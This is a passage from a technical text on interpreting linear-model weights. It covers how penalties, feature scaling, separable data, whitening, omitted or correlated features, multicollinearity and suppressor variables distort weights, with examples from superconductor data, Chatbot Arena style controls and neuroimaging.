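Raw weights are very uncertain for rare features. In a set of 2,000 texts, half of them positive, a word with a frequency of 1% appears in 20 texts. If 19 of those 20 are positive, an unpenalised model with this word as its only feature gives it a weight of about 3.0. If 18 are positive, the weight is about 2.2, so changing the label of one text lowers the weight by a quarter. If all 20 are positive, the best-fitting weight is infinite. A list of the largest raw weights from an unpenalised model is therefore likely to contain many rare words that happened to occur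 with only one label.

### How a penalty changes reliance

Without a penalty, changing a feature's units changes its weight but not the model's predictions. An L1 or L2 penalty depends on the numerical size of the weight, whatever the units, so changing the units also changes the predictions.

This is easiest to see in a ridge regression with one feature. Let z be a feature with mean 0 and variance 1, whose covariance with the target y is 0.5. The model receives not z itself but x = gz, where g depends on the choice of units. With a penalty strength of 1, training minimises

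E[(y − wgz)²] + w² = E[y²] − gw + (g² + 1)w².

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = 0.5g/(g² + 1).

The model's reliance on the feature is the change in its prediction when z rises by one standard deviation, which is gw = 0.5g²/(g² + 1).

| Scale g | Weight without penalty | Weight with penalty | Reliance with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.00 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
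| 3 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Without the penalty, the reliance would be 0.50 in every row. With the penalty, going from g = 1 to g = 10 cuts the weight to a fifth but doubles the reliance. The first and last rows have the same penalised weight, but the reliance is 100 times as large in the last row. So a raw weight of 0.05 could belong to a feature that barely affects the model's predictions or to one that affects them nearly as much as it would without the penalty.

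The penalty discourages reliance on a feature less when the feature's numerical values are larger. If a feature has standard deviation g, the model needs a weight of r/g to change the prediction by r per standard deviation, and that weight adds r²/g² to the quantity that training minimises. A shortcut recorded in grams will therefore influence the model more than the same shortcut recorded in kilograms. Multiplying the weight by the standard deviation after training correctly measures this influence but does not undo the effect of the units.

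Statisticians therefore usually rescale features before they fit a penalised model. *A Weakly Informative Default Prior Distribution for Logistic and Other Regression Models* (Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues, 2008) recommends scaling every feature that isn't yes-or-no to a standard deviation of 0.5 before placing a prior distribution on the weights. The prior pulls the weights towards zero, like the Laplace prior in Sharma and colleagues' study of sycophancy.

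The choice of scale can determine which features get large weights. Larsson and Wallin fitted linear models with an L1 penalty to several datasets twice, dividing each feature first by its standard deviation and then by its largest absolute value. They converted all the weights back to the original units. In the w1a dataset, the five largest weights under the first scaling were between 1.4 and 1.8. Under the second, two of those five were zero and the other three were at most 0.78. In the triazines dataset, the five largest weights under the first scaling were all zero under the second.

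They also worked out how a penalty treats rare yes-or-no features. Suppose a linear regression has n cases, no noise and no correlation between features, and that a feature's true weight is β (above zero) and its variance is V = q(1 − q). If the model uses the feature as it stands, 0 or 1, the fitted weight is

- βnV/(nV + λ₂) with an L2 penalty, and
- β − λ₁/(nV) with an L1 penalty, or zero if that would be negative.

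Larsson and Wallin add the penalties to the total loss, not the average, so a strength of 10 is fairly weak for 1,000 cases. If a feature's true weight is 1 and it appears in half the cases, its fitted weight is 0.96 under either penalty. If it appears in only 1% of cases, its fitted weight is 0.50 under the L2 penalty and 0 under the L1 penalty.

Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes this difference under the L2 penalty. The L1 penalty requires dividing by the variance instead. But the rescaling makes the estimated weights vary more from sample to sample. If a model has both penalties, no such rescaling removes the difference, but adjusting the strength of the penalties for each feature does.

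Real features are usually correlated, so Larsson and Wallin also ran simulations with 500 cases and 1,000 features, some of them correlated. Twenty features had a true weight of 1. One of these was present in 99% of cases, which poses the same problem as being absent in 99%. Without rescaling, its fitted weight was consistently zero.

A penalty can therefore keep a rare shortcut off a list of the largest weights. But the model uses the shrunken weight to make its predictions, so a penalised model would also harm the applicants from the women's college less than an unpenalised one would.

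### Weights that grow without limit

A penalty matters even more when the training data are linearly separable, meaning that a linear model can classify every example correctly. If one set of weights does this, doubling all the weights and the constant doubles every log-odds, which makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss. For example, if the log-odds are 1 in the right direction for every example, the average log loss is 0.31. Doubling the weights and the constant lowers it to 0.13, and multiplying them by ten lowers it to 0.00005. Scaling them up further always lowers the loss, so without a penalty there are no best weights.

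Data are usually separable when there are more features than examples. The newsgroup classifier had nearly four times as many words as training posts, so some set of weights almost certainly classifies every training post correctly.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens to the weights in this case. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. After t steps, the list of weights is approximately

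w(t) = ŵ log t,

plus a remainder that grows far more slowly, if at all. Here ŵ is the max-margin solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every example log-odds of at least 1 in the right direction. Because of the logarithm, the weights are about twice as large after a million steps as after a thousand. A rule that flags every weight above 2, say, could then give a different answer depending on when somebody stopped the training.

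The ratios between the weights do settle, since the weight vector turns towards the direction of ŵ. But the difference in direction shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t, while the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, so the ratios may still be changing long after the loss looks negligible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as growth in the size of the weights, with a slow rotation towards the max-margin solution. The ratios also depend on the training algorithm. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, has a different bias.

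An L2 penalty of any strength gives the weights a finite optimum, but its strength largely determines their size. Suppose a single feature always equals the label, +1 or −1, and we add λ₂w² to the average log loss. The best weight is then 1.2 for λ₂ = 0.1, 4.7 for λ₂ = 0.001 and 8.7 for λ₂ = 0.00001. The data are the same in all three cases, and the classifier makes no errors with any of these weights.

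### Whitening the features

The max-margin solution has the smallest weights in whatever units the data are in, so it also favours features with large values. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can make a model rely more on spurious features. The paper studies linear probes, which are linear models trained on a neural network's internal activations.

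Activations tend to be correlated, so the argument uses combinations of them, called directions, that are uncorrelated with each other. Let Vₖ be the variance along direction k, and let rₖ be the per-SD weight along it. The sum of squared weights is then

r₁²/V₁ + r₂²/V₂ + r₃²/V₃ + …

This is the same r²/g² as in the one-feature ridge regression, where the variance was g². Relying on a direction with a variance of 100 adds a hundredth as much to the sum as relying equally on a direction with a variance of 1. The max-margin solution can therefore favour a high-variance direction even if a low-variance one separates the labels better. An L2 penalty of fixed strength has the same bias because it adds the same sum, multiplied by that strength, to the loss.

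Holstege and colleagues call this a *simplicity bias*, because researchers often define simple features as those with high variance. They think it leads to shortcuts because earlier work found that spurious features tend to be simple. Their remedy, whitening, divides the data along each direction by its standard deviation, so that every direction has a variance of 1. Standardising each activation separately doesn't achieve this if the activations are correlated. For example, two standardised activations with a correlation of 0.9 have a variance of 1.9 along the direction in which they rise together and 0.1 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls, so the penalty is still 19 times as heavy in the second direction.

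They first tried whitening on simulated data with 1,000 training examples. A core feature was the label, +1 or −1, plus a little noise. A spurious feature was similar but five times as large, and it matched the label in only 90% of examples. The rest, up to about 2,000 features, were pure noise. Ordinary logistic regression relied heavily on the spurious feature and used the noise features to memorise the examples where the spurious feature didn't match the label. After whitening, it relied mainly on the core feature.

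Holstege and colleagues also derive the weights that the max-margin solution approaches on large whitened datasets with more noise features than examples. With the simulation's settings, their formulas give weights of about 0.97 for the core feature and 0.004 for the spurious one when converted back to the original units. Making the spurious feature ten times larger would make its weight ten times smaller without changing how much the model relies on it.

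They then tested probes on Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy is measured on the combination of bird and background for which the model is least accurate. Whitening the activations raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points compared with leaving them unchanged, and by 23.6 points compared with standardising them.

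Standardising was therefore about 10 points worse than doing nothing. Holstege and colleagues found that standardising reduced the probe's preference for high-variance directions, though less than whitening did, so the simplicity bias doesn't explain the gap. This result is a reason to doubt that standardising features by default helps avoid shortcuts.

Whitening also significantly improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender. With a newer neural network, standardising did about as well there as whitening. Whitening made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious feature is negation words such as "not". The researchers suggest that negation may not be a simple feature and that the model may need it to do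 the task.

Whitening doesn't require knowing in advance which feature is spurious. But it treats all high-variance directions alike, so it could also reduce a model's reliance on a genuine feature with high variance. It also scales up directions with almost no variance, which may contain only noise. Holstege and colleagues limit this by adjusting the estimated variances before they whiten the data. Whitened weights apply to mixtures of the original features, so anyone interpreting them has to convert them back first.

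### Features left out of the model

A weight in a logistic regression can also shrink because a predictor is missing, even if it is independent of the predictors in the model. This doesn't happen in ordinary linear regression, where omitting an independent predictor doesn't change the other weights on average.

Suppose that the true log-odds are x + 3z, where x and z are independent and each is −1 or +1 equally often. A model with both features will learn weights of 1 and 3, given enough data. A model with only x has to average over the two values of z:

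| | x = −1 | x = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if z = −1 | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| Probability if z = +1 | 88.1% | 98.2% |
| Average | 44.9% | 55.1% |

The log-odds of 55.1% are 0.20 and the log-odds of 44.9% are −0.20, so the weight of x is 0.20 instead of 1. Changing x from −1 to +1 multiplies the odds by 7.4 in either row for z, but by 1.5 in the average row.

Mood, in *Logistic Regression*, a much-discussed article for sociologists from 2010, explains this with a hidden score. The outcome is "yes" if the score is above zero, and the score is the sum of the features' effects and random noise. Logistic regression fixes the variance of the noise at 3.29. A missing predictor adds to the real noise, so the model has to shrink every weight to keep the noise at its fixed size. If the missing predictor is independent of the others and has true weight β₂ and variance V₂, the other weights shrink by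 a factor of roughly

√3.29/√(3.29 + β₂²V₂).

In Mood's simulations, leaving out a normally distributed predictor with a variance of 1 reduced a true weight of 1 to 0.95 when the missing predictor's own weight was 0.5, to 0.84 when it was 1, and to 0.61 when it was 2. The formula gives 0.97, 0.88 and 0.67, so it slightly underestimates the shrinkage. For x + 3z, it gives 0.52, but the correct value is 0.20. The error is much larger here because z is always −1 or +1, which makes the noise very different from the bell-shaped curve that the model assumes.

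Mood considers it safe to compare weights within one model, because leaving out an independent predictor shrinks them all together. Problems arise when comparing weights between models with different features, or between groups of people whose outcomes are harder or easier to predict. In UCLA's honours-class example, adding reading score and sex lowered the weight on mathematics. Mood argues that the change of scale from adding predictors can only raise a weight, so the fall must have come from correlations between the features and would have been larger without the change of scale.

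Mood suggests comparing average changes in probability instead. In the example with x and z, changing x from −1 to +1 raises the probability by an average of 10.1 percentage points in both models. She also suggests dividing each weight by the estimated standard deviation of the hidden score, but this works less well here because the two weights become 0.27 and 0.11.

The weights 1 and 0.20 are both correct. The weight of 1 describes the effect of x among cases with the same z, and 0.20 describes its effect when z is unknown. Replying to Mood in *Logistic regression*, Buis (2015) argues that researchers can often make the comparisons she warned about. But a fixed cut-off on weights is still risky, because a cut-off of 0.5 would flag x in the full model but not in the smaller one.

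The same effect can confuse someone who tests a suspected shortcut by removing it and retraining the model. If z is the shortcut and x is a genuine feature, removing z cuts the weight of x by 80%. On average, x still changes the probability by as much as before, but its smaller weight may make it look as if the retrained model has stopped using x too.

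## What happens to the weights when features are correlated?

Leaving out an independent feature shrinks all the other weights together. Leaving out or adding a correlated feature can also move weight from one feature to another, or turn a positive weight negative.

### Marginal and conditional association

A feature's marginal association with the label is how well it predicts the label on its own. Its conditional association is how well it predicts the label among cases with the same values of the other features. A weight reflects the conditional association, but people who ask whether a feature is associated with the label usually mean the marginal one.

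Cue A gets a weight of 1.39 with or without cue B in the model, because the cues' errors are independent given the label. Suppose a third cue, C, is a noisy reading of B that equals B 95% of the time, with random errors. Since B matches the label 90% of the time, C matches it in 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86% of cases. On its own, C would get a weight of ln(0.86/0.14) = 1.82. But C adds no information about the label once B is known, so in a model with all three cues its weight is zero, while cue A still gets 1.39 despite being right less often than C.

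For example, B could record whether a photograph has water in the background, and C could record whether the caption mentions water. The model gives C no weight, but a model trained without B would rely on C.

### Copies share the weight

Datasets often record the same fact several times. The words "nntp", "posting" and "host" in the newsgroup data come from one header, so they nearly always appear together. Suppose the data contain the 90% cue five times, alongside one copy of the 80% cue. The model is then

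log-odds = 1.39A + (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + w₅)B.

The predictions depend only on the sum of the five weights, and the log loss is lowest when that sum is 2.20. There are infinitely many ways to reach it:

| Weights on the five copies | Sum | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.20 | 4.83 | 2.20 |
| 0.44, 0.44, 0.44, 0.44, 0.44 | 2.20 | 0.97 | 2.20 |
| 5.00, −2.80, 0, 0, 0 | 2.20 | 32.84 | 7.80 |

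For a given total, the sum of squared weights is smallest when the weights are equal, so even an L2 penalty too weak to change the total noticeably will produce the weights in the second row. Each copy gets a weight of 0.44, less than a third of the weight on the 80% cue.

If the copied cue is the background and the other cue is the bird's shape, a weight screen with a cut-off of 1 flags the genuine feature and misses the shortcut. Scaling the weights by standard deviation doesn't help, since all six features have a standard deviation of 1. The model still relies on the background exactly as much as before, because the five copies always change together and flipping them moves the log-odds by the same 4.39. Two copies, with a weight of 1.10 each, would have been enough to reverse the ranking.

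With a stronger penalty, copying a cue makes the model rely on it more. In a model that contains only the 90% cue, with λ₂ = 0.1, a single copy gets a weight of 0.92, while five copies get 0.32 each, for a total of 1.62. Each weight is about two thirds smaller, but the model's total reliance on the cue is about three quarters greater. This happens because spreading the same total over five weights divides the penalty on it by five, which has the same effect as multiplying the cue's values by √5.

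### What an L1 penalty does with copies

The last column of the table shows why an L1 penalty behaves differently. The sum of absolute values is 2.20 in both the first and second rows, so the penalty is the same for both. Only splits with opposite signs, such as the third row, get a larger penalty. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proves for linear regression that identical features get identical weights under any strictly convex penalty, which includes L2, whereas under L1 every split of their total weight with matching signs is equally good. Which copy gets the weight may depend only on the order in which the software updates the weights.

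Because near-copies differ slightly, there is usually a single best L1 solution, but random variation in the sample determines which copy it keeps. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove this for a simple case. The target depends strongly on a hidden variable and less strongly on an observed feature. The hidden variable also has two equally good observed proxies, each equal to it plus a little noise. As the L1 penalty decreases from a very high level, one of the proxies enters the model first, with equal probability for each. With high probability, the weaker feature enters next, before the other proxy.

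One precaution is stability selection, which refits the model on many random halves of the data and counts how often each feature gets a non-zero weight. With correlated features, this can make things worse. One of Faletto and Bien's simulations had 200 cases and 100 features. Ten features were proxies that each had a correlation of 0.9 with a hidden variable, ten were weaker but genuine predictors, and 80 were noise. Any one of the proxies would have been the most useful single feature for prediction, but each fit tended to pick a different proxy, so many of the weak predictors ranked above them. Someone who used this method to check for a shortcut with ten near-copies could conclude that none of them mattered much.

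Faletto and Bien's remedy is to count how often at least one feature from a correlated group is selected. The same idea works for a weight screen. Adding the contributions of all five copies before applying the cut-off gives 2.20, and the shortcut ranks first again. This requires somebody to decide which features belong together.

Zou and Hastie's own remedy, the elastic net, uses both penalties at once. The L1 part still sets many weights to zero, while the L2 part pulls the weights of similar features together. For two features with correlation ρ and weights of the same sign, they prove that the difference between the weights, relative to the size of the target, is at most

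√(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂.

This limit applies before a final rescaling that undoes some of the shrinkage. Raising the correlation from 0.9 to 0.999 makes the limit ten times smaller.

An example with six features shows how L1 and elastic net weights differ. Three of the features are noisy copies of one hidden variable, one of them with its sign reversed. The other three are noisy copies of a second variable that has a tenth of the effect. With 100 cases, the L1 weights changed erratically as the penalty varied and did not show that the features formed groups. The elastic net weights changed smoothly and separated the three important features from the three trivial ones.

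On real data, an L1 model and an elastic net can keep different features even when the correlations are moderate. Zou and Hastie fitted both to prostate cancer data with eight clinical measures, none of them correlated above 0.76. Each model kept five measures, but only the L1 model kept the amount of benign enlargement, and only the elastic net kept how far the cancer had penetrated the capsule around the prostate. A feature's absence from either model is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't matter.

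The elastic net makes groups of correlated features easier to see by spreading the weight across them, but this may leave every copy below a weight screen's cut-off. An L1 penalty at least leaves one copy with a large weight for the screen to find.

### Why the weights become unstable

Correlated features also make weights less certain. This is easiest to derive for a linear regression without a penalty. Suppose feature xⱼ has a variance of 1, and let uⱼ be the part of xⱼ that the best linear model can't predict from the other features. If the model's predictions have an R² of Rⱼ², then uⱼ has a variance of 1 − Rⱼ².

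The weight on xⱼ in the full regression is the same as the slope from regressing the target on uⱼ alone, because a weight describes changes in xⱼ with the other features held fixed, and uⱼ is the only part of xⱼ that still varies. The sampling variance of a slope is the variance of the noise, σ², divided by the number of cases and by the variance of the feature. Therefore

variance of wⱼ = σ²/(n(1 − Rⱼ²)) = (σ²/n) × 1/(1 − Rⱼ²).

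The last factor is the variance inflation factor. It is 1 when the other features can't predict feature j at all. When Rⱼ² is 0.99, it is 100, so the standard error, the square root of the variance, is ten times as large as when Rⱼ² is 0.

For example, with 1,000 cases and a noise variance of 1, the standard error is 0.03 for an uncorrelated feature and 0.32 for one with an R² of 0.99. If the true weight is 0.2, the estimate for the correlated feature will have the wrong sign in about a quarter of samples. Reducing its standard error to 0.03 would take 100,000 cases.

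Logistic regression works in much the same way, except that an example with predicted probability p counts in proportion to p(1 − p), both in the fit and in the regression that gives Rⱼ². Since Rⱼ² measures how well all the other features together predict feature j, it can be close to 1 even if no pair of features is highly correlated, so checking pairwise correlations isn't enough.

The formula may still understate the variance of the weights. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* that it treats the features as fixed and counts only the noise in the target. Feature values also differ between samples. These differences add nothing to the variance if the true relation is linear and the errors are unrelated to the features, but real data rarely meet both conditions exactly.

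### Large weights with opposite signs

Instability would be a smaller problem if more data always cured it. But correlated features can get large weights of opposite signs in very large datasets too. Sharma, Liu and colleagues explain this with two features that have a variance of 1 and a positive correlation r with each other. Let c₁ and c₂ be their correlations with the target, which also has a variance of 1. The least-squares weights are

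w₁ = ½[(c₁ + c₂)/(1 + r) + (c₁ − c₂)/(1 − r)]

w₂ = ½[(c₁ + c₂)/(1 + r) − (c₁ − c₂)/(1 − r)].

The first term in each bracket comes from what the features have in common and is the same for both weights. The second comes from the difference between the features and has opposite signs in the two weights. If r is 0.99, the second term divides c₁ − c₂ by 0.01, so a tiny gap between the correlations c₁ and c₂ becomes a large gap between the weights. An L2 penalty adds λ₂ to both denominators.

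The table below applies the formulas with r = 0.99 and c₁ = 0.50.

| c₂ | Weights without penalty | R² without penalty | Weights with λ₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 1.25 and −0.75 | 0.26 | 0.33 and 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 and 0.24 |
| 0.52 | −0.74 and 1.26 | 0.28 | 0.15 and 0.33 |

Both features are positively correlated with the target in every row. Without a penalty, changing one correlation by 0.04 swaps which feature has the negative weight but hardly changes the model's accuracy. In a sample of 100 cases, chance alone could produce a gap of 0.02 between c₁ and c₂.

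The predictions in the first row equal 0.25(x₁ + x₂) + 1.00(x₁ − x₂). The difference has four times the weight of the sum, but its standard deviation is only 0.14, compared with 2.0 for the sum. The difference therefore contributes 0.14 to the spread of the predictions, and the sum contributes 0.49. The effects of the large weights on x₁ and x₂ mostly cancel out. Raising x₁ by one standard deviation while keeping x₂ fixed would change x₁ − x₂ by seven of its standard deviations, which is about as unrealistic as someone in the wage data gaining years of experience without ageing.

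A negative weight on a feature that is positively correlated with the target can also improve predictions by cancelling noise in another feature.

### Weights in a model of superconductors

With more than two features, Sharma, Liu and colleagues split the data into the same uncorrelated directions that whitening uses. They call these eigenmodes, and the variance along each one is its eigenvalue (with two features, 1 + r for the sum and 1 − r for the difference). The least-squares solution divides each direction's association with the target by its eigenvalue, so directions in which the data hardly vary can dominate the weights. The researchers argue that similar features tend to have opposite signs in these directions, because subtracting one near-copy from another leaves little variance.

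They tested this on a dataset of 21,263 superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a critical temperature. The task is to predict that temperature from 81 features. One is the number of elements in the material. The others are ten summaries, such as the mean, geometric mean and range, of each of eight properties of those elements, such as atomic mass and atomic radius. Many of the summaries have nearly the same value, and the eigenvalues range from 31.5 to 0.00005.

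The researchers first fitted an unpenalised linear regression to 500 random samples of 810 materials, ten for each feature. The predictions were good, but many features' weights varied between samples by at least their average size. With 16,200 materials per sample, the weights varied far less, and R² was 0.738 on the training data and 0.735 on the test data, so there was almost no overfitting. But the average weights barely changed, and some still had odd signs. For example, the mean and the geometric mean of atomic mass had weights of opposite signs, although both correlate with the critical temperature in the same direction.

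The weighted mean of atomic radius had a variance inflation factor of around 10,000, which means that the other 80 features predict it with an R² of about 0.9999. The standard error of its weight is about 100 times what it would be without the correlations. Its weight was also one of the largest in the model, so a weight screen would put it near the top of the list, even though almost all of it could be reconstructed from the other features.

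A model can have such weights and still predict well. If the target has variance 1, moving the weights a distance of 1 along the direction with the smallest eigenvalue raises the average squared error by only 0.00005. Physicists call directions like this soft modes because moving along them takes little energy.

Sharma, Liu and colleagues regard opposite weights on similar quantities as physically inconsistent. That may be too harsh for the mean and geometric mean of atomic mass. The gap between these two means grows as the masses become more unequal, so it measures how much the masses of the elements vary. Opposite weights that recur in large samples could reflect a real effect of that variation. But neither weight would then describe the effect of heavier atoms, as most readers would assume.

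With a ridge penalty of λ₂ = 0.1, the weights varied much less between samples and most of the sign flips disappeared, even with only 810 materials. The predictions stayed good. The researchers also prove that the largest inflation factor, in a version adapted to ridge, can't exceed 1/(4λ₂). A penalty of 0.025 is therefore enough to keep every feature at or below 10, the usual threshold for severe collinearity.

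Different values of the penalty λ₂ can give very different weights with almost the same accuracy, so choosing the value that predicts best doesn't establish which weights are right. As λ₂ grows, the weights become proportional to each feature's own correlation with the target. Raising the penalty therefore gradually replaces conditional associations with marginal ones, and the weights at λ₂ = 0.1 are a mixture of the two. Someone who wants marginal associations can calculate them directly, without choosing a penalty.

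The researchers found similar problems in simulated data on how particles move in a glass-forming liquid. The data has 60 features, which are six physical quantities each averaged over ten distances. *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (2025), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, reports a ratio of largest to smallest eigenvalue of about 10¹⁸ for such data, where a ratio above 1,000 indicates a problem. The researchers conclude that people should choose a smaller set of features before interpreting the weights, but leave open how to choose it. Using fewer features makes the weights more stable, but the weight on each remaining feature then also reflects its removed near-copies.

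### Length and lists in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena shows how much a weight can depend on which features someone thought to measure. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the research group behind the site tried to separate the style of chatbots' answers from their substance. Its model is a logistic regression in which

log-odds that answer A wins = (strength of chatbot A − strength of chatbot B) + weighted differences in style.

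The style features are the answer's length and its numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. Each difference is (A − B)/(A + B), which LMSYS then normalises so that the weights are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. LMSYS fitted the model with all four features, with the three formatting features, and with length alone:

| Features in the model | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
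|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Adding length to the model cuts the weight on lists by 72%, while adding the formatting features cuts the weight on length by only 7%. A cut-off of 0.1 would flag lists in the second model and clear them in the first, although both models use the same votes and answers.

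It would be natural to explain the contrast by saying that length is the real cause and lists are a proxy for it. The arithmetic is less conclusive. In a linear regression, leaving out length changes the weight on lists in a simple way:

weight without length = weight with length + (weight on length × b),

where b is the average difference in length that goes with one more unit of lists when the other features stay the same. This is only approximate for logistic regression, but the approximation should be reasonable for weights this small. Here 0.111 = 0.031 + 0.249b, so b is about 0.32. In the other direction, the weight on length rises by 0.018 when the formatting features are missing. Their weights add up to 0.074, so the corresponding average is 0.018/0.074, or about 0.24.

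The two averages are similar, and both suggest a moderate correlation. The weight on lists changes much more because leaving out a feature shifts part of its weight onto correlated features, and length has a large weight while the formatting features have small ones. The larger weight on lists comes from comparing answers with similar headers and bold text, and the smaller one from comparing answers that are also similar in length.

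The chatbots' strengths are weights in the same regression, so they too depend on which other features it includes. One version of Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked 10th without any control for style. It ranked 8th when LMSYS controlled only for length, 13th when it controlled only for formatting, and 10th when it controlled for both. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th with both controls.

By the same formula, the weight on length could shrink if someone measured another feature correlated with it. LMSYS notes that its analysis is observational and that length may correlate with answer quality. It gives the example of a reasoning question, where explaining the steps can make an answer both longer and better. Nobody measured quality separately from the votes, so some of the 0.249 may be a reward for good explanations. If so, controlling for length unfairly lowers the ranking of chatbots that explain their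 reasoning well. LMSYS planned randomised trials to find out.

### Tone and waiting time

A 2025 follow-up, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added the number of emojis and the tone of each answer. A language model put the tone into one of five categories. The researchers fitted the regression with and without length and formatting:

| Tone | With length and formatting | Without them |
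|---|---|---|
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

The weight on a neutral tone is nearly twice as large when the model doesn't include length and formatting. We would expect this if neutral answers tend to be shorter and plainer than cheerful ones, because the weight on tone would then include some of the penalty for being short.

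The weight on a very negative tone changes sign, but it is tiny in both models. It would move a 50% chance of winning to 49.9% in one and to 50.02% in the other, and the researchers give no standard errors. The sign of any single tone's weight is also hard to interpret, because every answer has exactly one of the five tones. If the regression treats tones as yes-or-no features, like the differences in style, then A's tone counts as +1 and B's as −1, so the five differences always add up to zero. Adding the same amount to all five weights (before normalising) would then not change any prediction. The votes can determine the differences between the weights, but where zero falls among them depends on a penalty or a software convention.

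Chen, Chiang and colleagues also report how often each tone beats each other tone, which is a marginal association. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and merely negative ones 65% of the time, but lose to positive and very positive ones. The researchers suggest that some users ask for harsh answers, such as by asking the chatbot to "roast" them. The regression doesn't include the user's request as a feature, so a single weight averages over people who asked for rudeness and people who didn't. Like LMSYS, the researchers warn of unobserved confounders. For example, a positive tone may correlate with answer quality.

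A surprising weight can suggest that the model is missing a feature. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time. Users preferred answers that took longer to load, even though people generally dislike waiting. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a longer wait with more careful thought, but adds that confounders outside the model could also explain the result.

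Controlling for loading time alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering from 2nd place to 7th. This correction removes a bias if users merely assume that slow answers are better, but if a model's slower answers really are better than its quick ones, it penalises slow models for quality that users were right to reward.

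## Can a feature unrelated to the label get a large weight?

Correlation between features can move weight from one predictor to another. It can also give a large weight to a feature that has no association with the label, if that feature helps the model cancel noise in another one. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

### Subtracting the noise

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain suppressors with two channels of a brain recording. The first channel picks up a brain signal s plus a heartbeat d, so x₁ = s + d. The second picks up only the heartbeat, so x₂ = d. The output of a linear model is then

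w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = w₁s + (w₁ + w₂)d.

Recovering s exactly requires w₁ = 1 and w₁ + w₂ = 0, so the weights are 1 and −1. The second channel contains none of the signal, but its weight is as large in magnitude as the first channel's. Haufe and colleagues worry that a surgeon could use such weights to locate a brain function and cut in the wrong place.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, give a medical example. Suppose a disease is equally common in men and women, and a blood marker reveals it, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex, so sex gets a weight. A clinician who sees that weight may wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex.

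### Two overlapping classes

Noise rarely cancels exactly. Suppose two classes are equally common, and x₁ averages +0.5 in one and −0.5 in the other, while x₂ averages 0 in both. Within each class, both features are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation 0.8.

Let u = x₁ − 0.8x₂, which is what remains of x₁ after subtracting the best prediction of it from x₂. Within each class, u is independent of x₂ and has a variance of 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36. Since x₂ has the same distribution in both classes, all the evidence about the class is in u, which averages +0.5 in one class and −0.5 in the other. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the two normal densities:

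log-odds = [(u + 0.5)² − (u − 0.5)²]/(2 × 0.36) = 2.78u = 2.78x₁ − 2.22x₂.

With any number of features, the same calculation gives w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where Σ is the covariance matrix within each class and μ₊ and μ₋ are the class averages.

A model using only x₁ would give it a weight of 1 and be right 69.1% of the time. Adding x₂ raises accuracy to 79.8%, even though x₂ on its own would get a weight of zero and predict the class no better than chance.

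A suppressor can even have the largest weight. Haufe and colleagues construct a case in which it gets twice the weight of the informative feature, with the same sign. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar case, with weights of about 0.4 for the informative feature and 0.9 for the suppressor. Both results depend on the units, because the suppressor varies much less than the informative feature. In the second case, the per-SD weights are 0.62 for the informative feature and 0.35 for the suppressor.

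With one informative feature and one suppressor, standardising always gives the informative feature the larger weight, but it may not when there are more features. Suppose two sensors both record the signal plus the noise, and a third records only the noise. With a very weak L2 penalty, the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. If the signal has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has one of 2, the per-SD weights are 1.12, 1.12 and −2, so the suppressor ranks first.

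### From weights to patterns

Weights describe how to combine the features to get the output. Haufe and colleagues recommend converting them into a *pattern*, which describes how much each feature differs, on average, when the output is one unit higher. For a model with one output, the conversion is

pattern = Σₓw / (variance of the output),

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the features over the whole dataset. Each entry is the covariance of one feature with the output, divided by the output's variance.

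In the heartbeat example, the output is s. The covariance of x₁ with s is the variance of s, and the covariance of x₂ with s is zero, so the pattern is (1, 0). In the two-class example, x₁ has a variance of 1.25 over the whole dataset, because the class averages differ, and the output has a variance of 4.71. The pattern is therefore

(1.25 × 2.78 − 0.8 × 2.22, 0.8 × 2.78 − 1 × 2.22)/4.71 = (0.36, 0).

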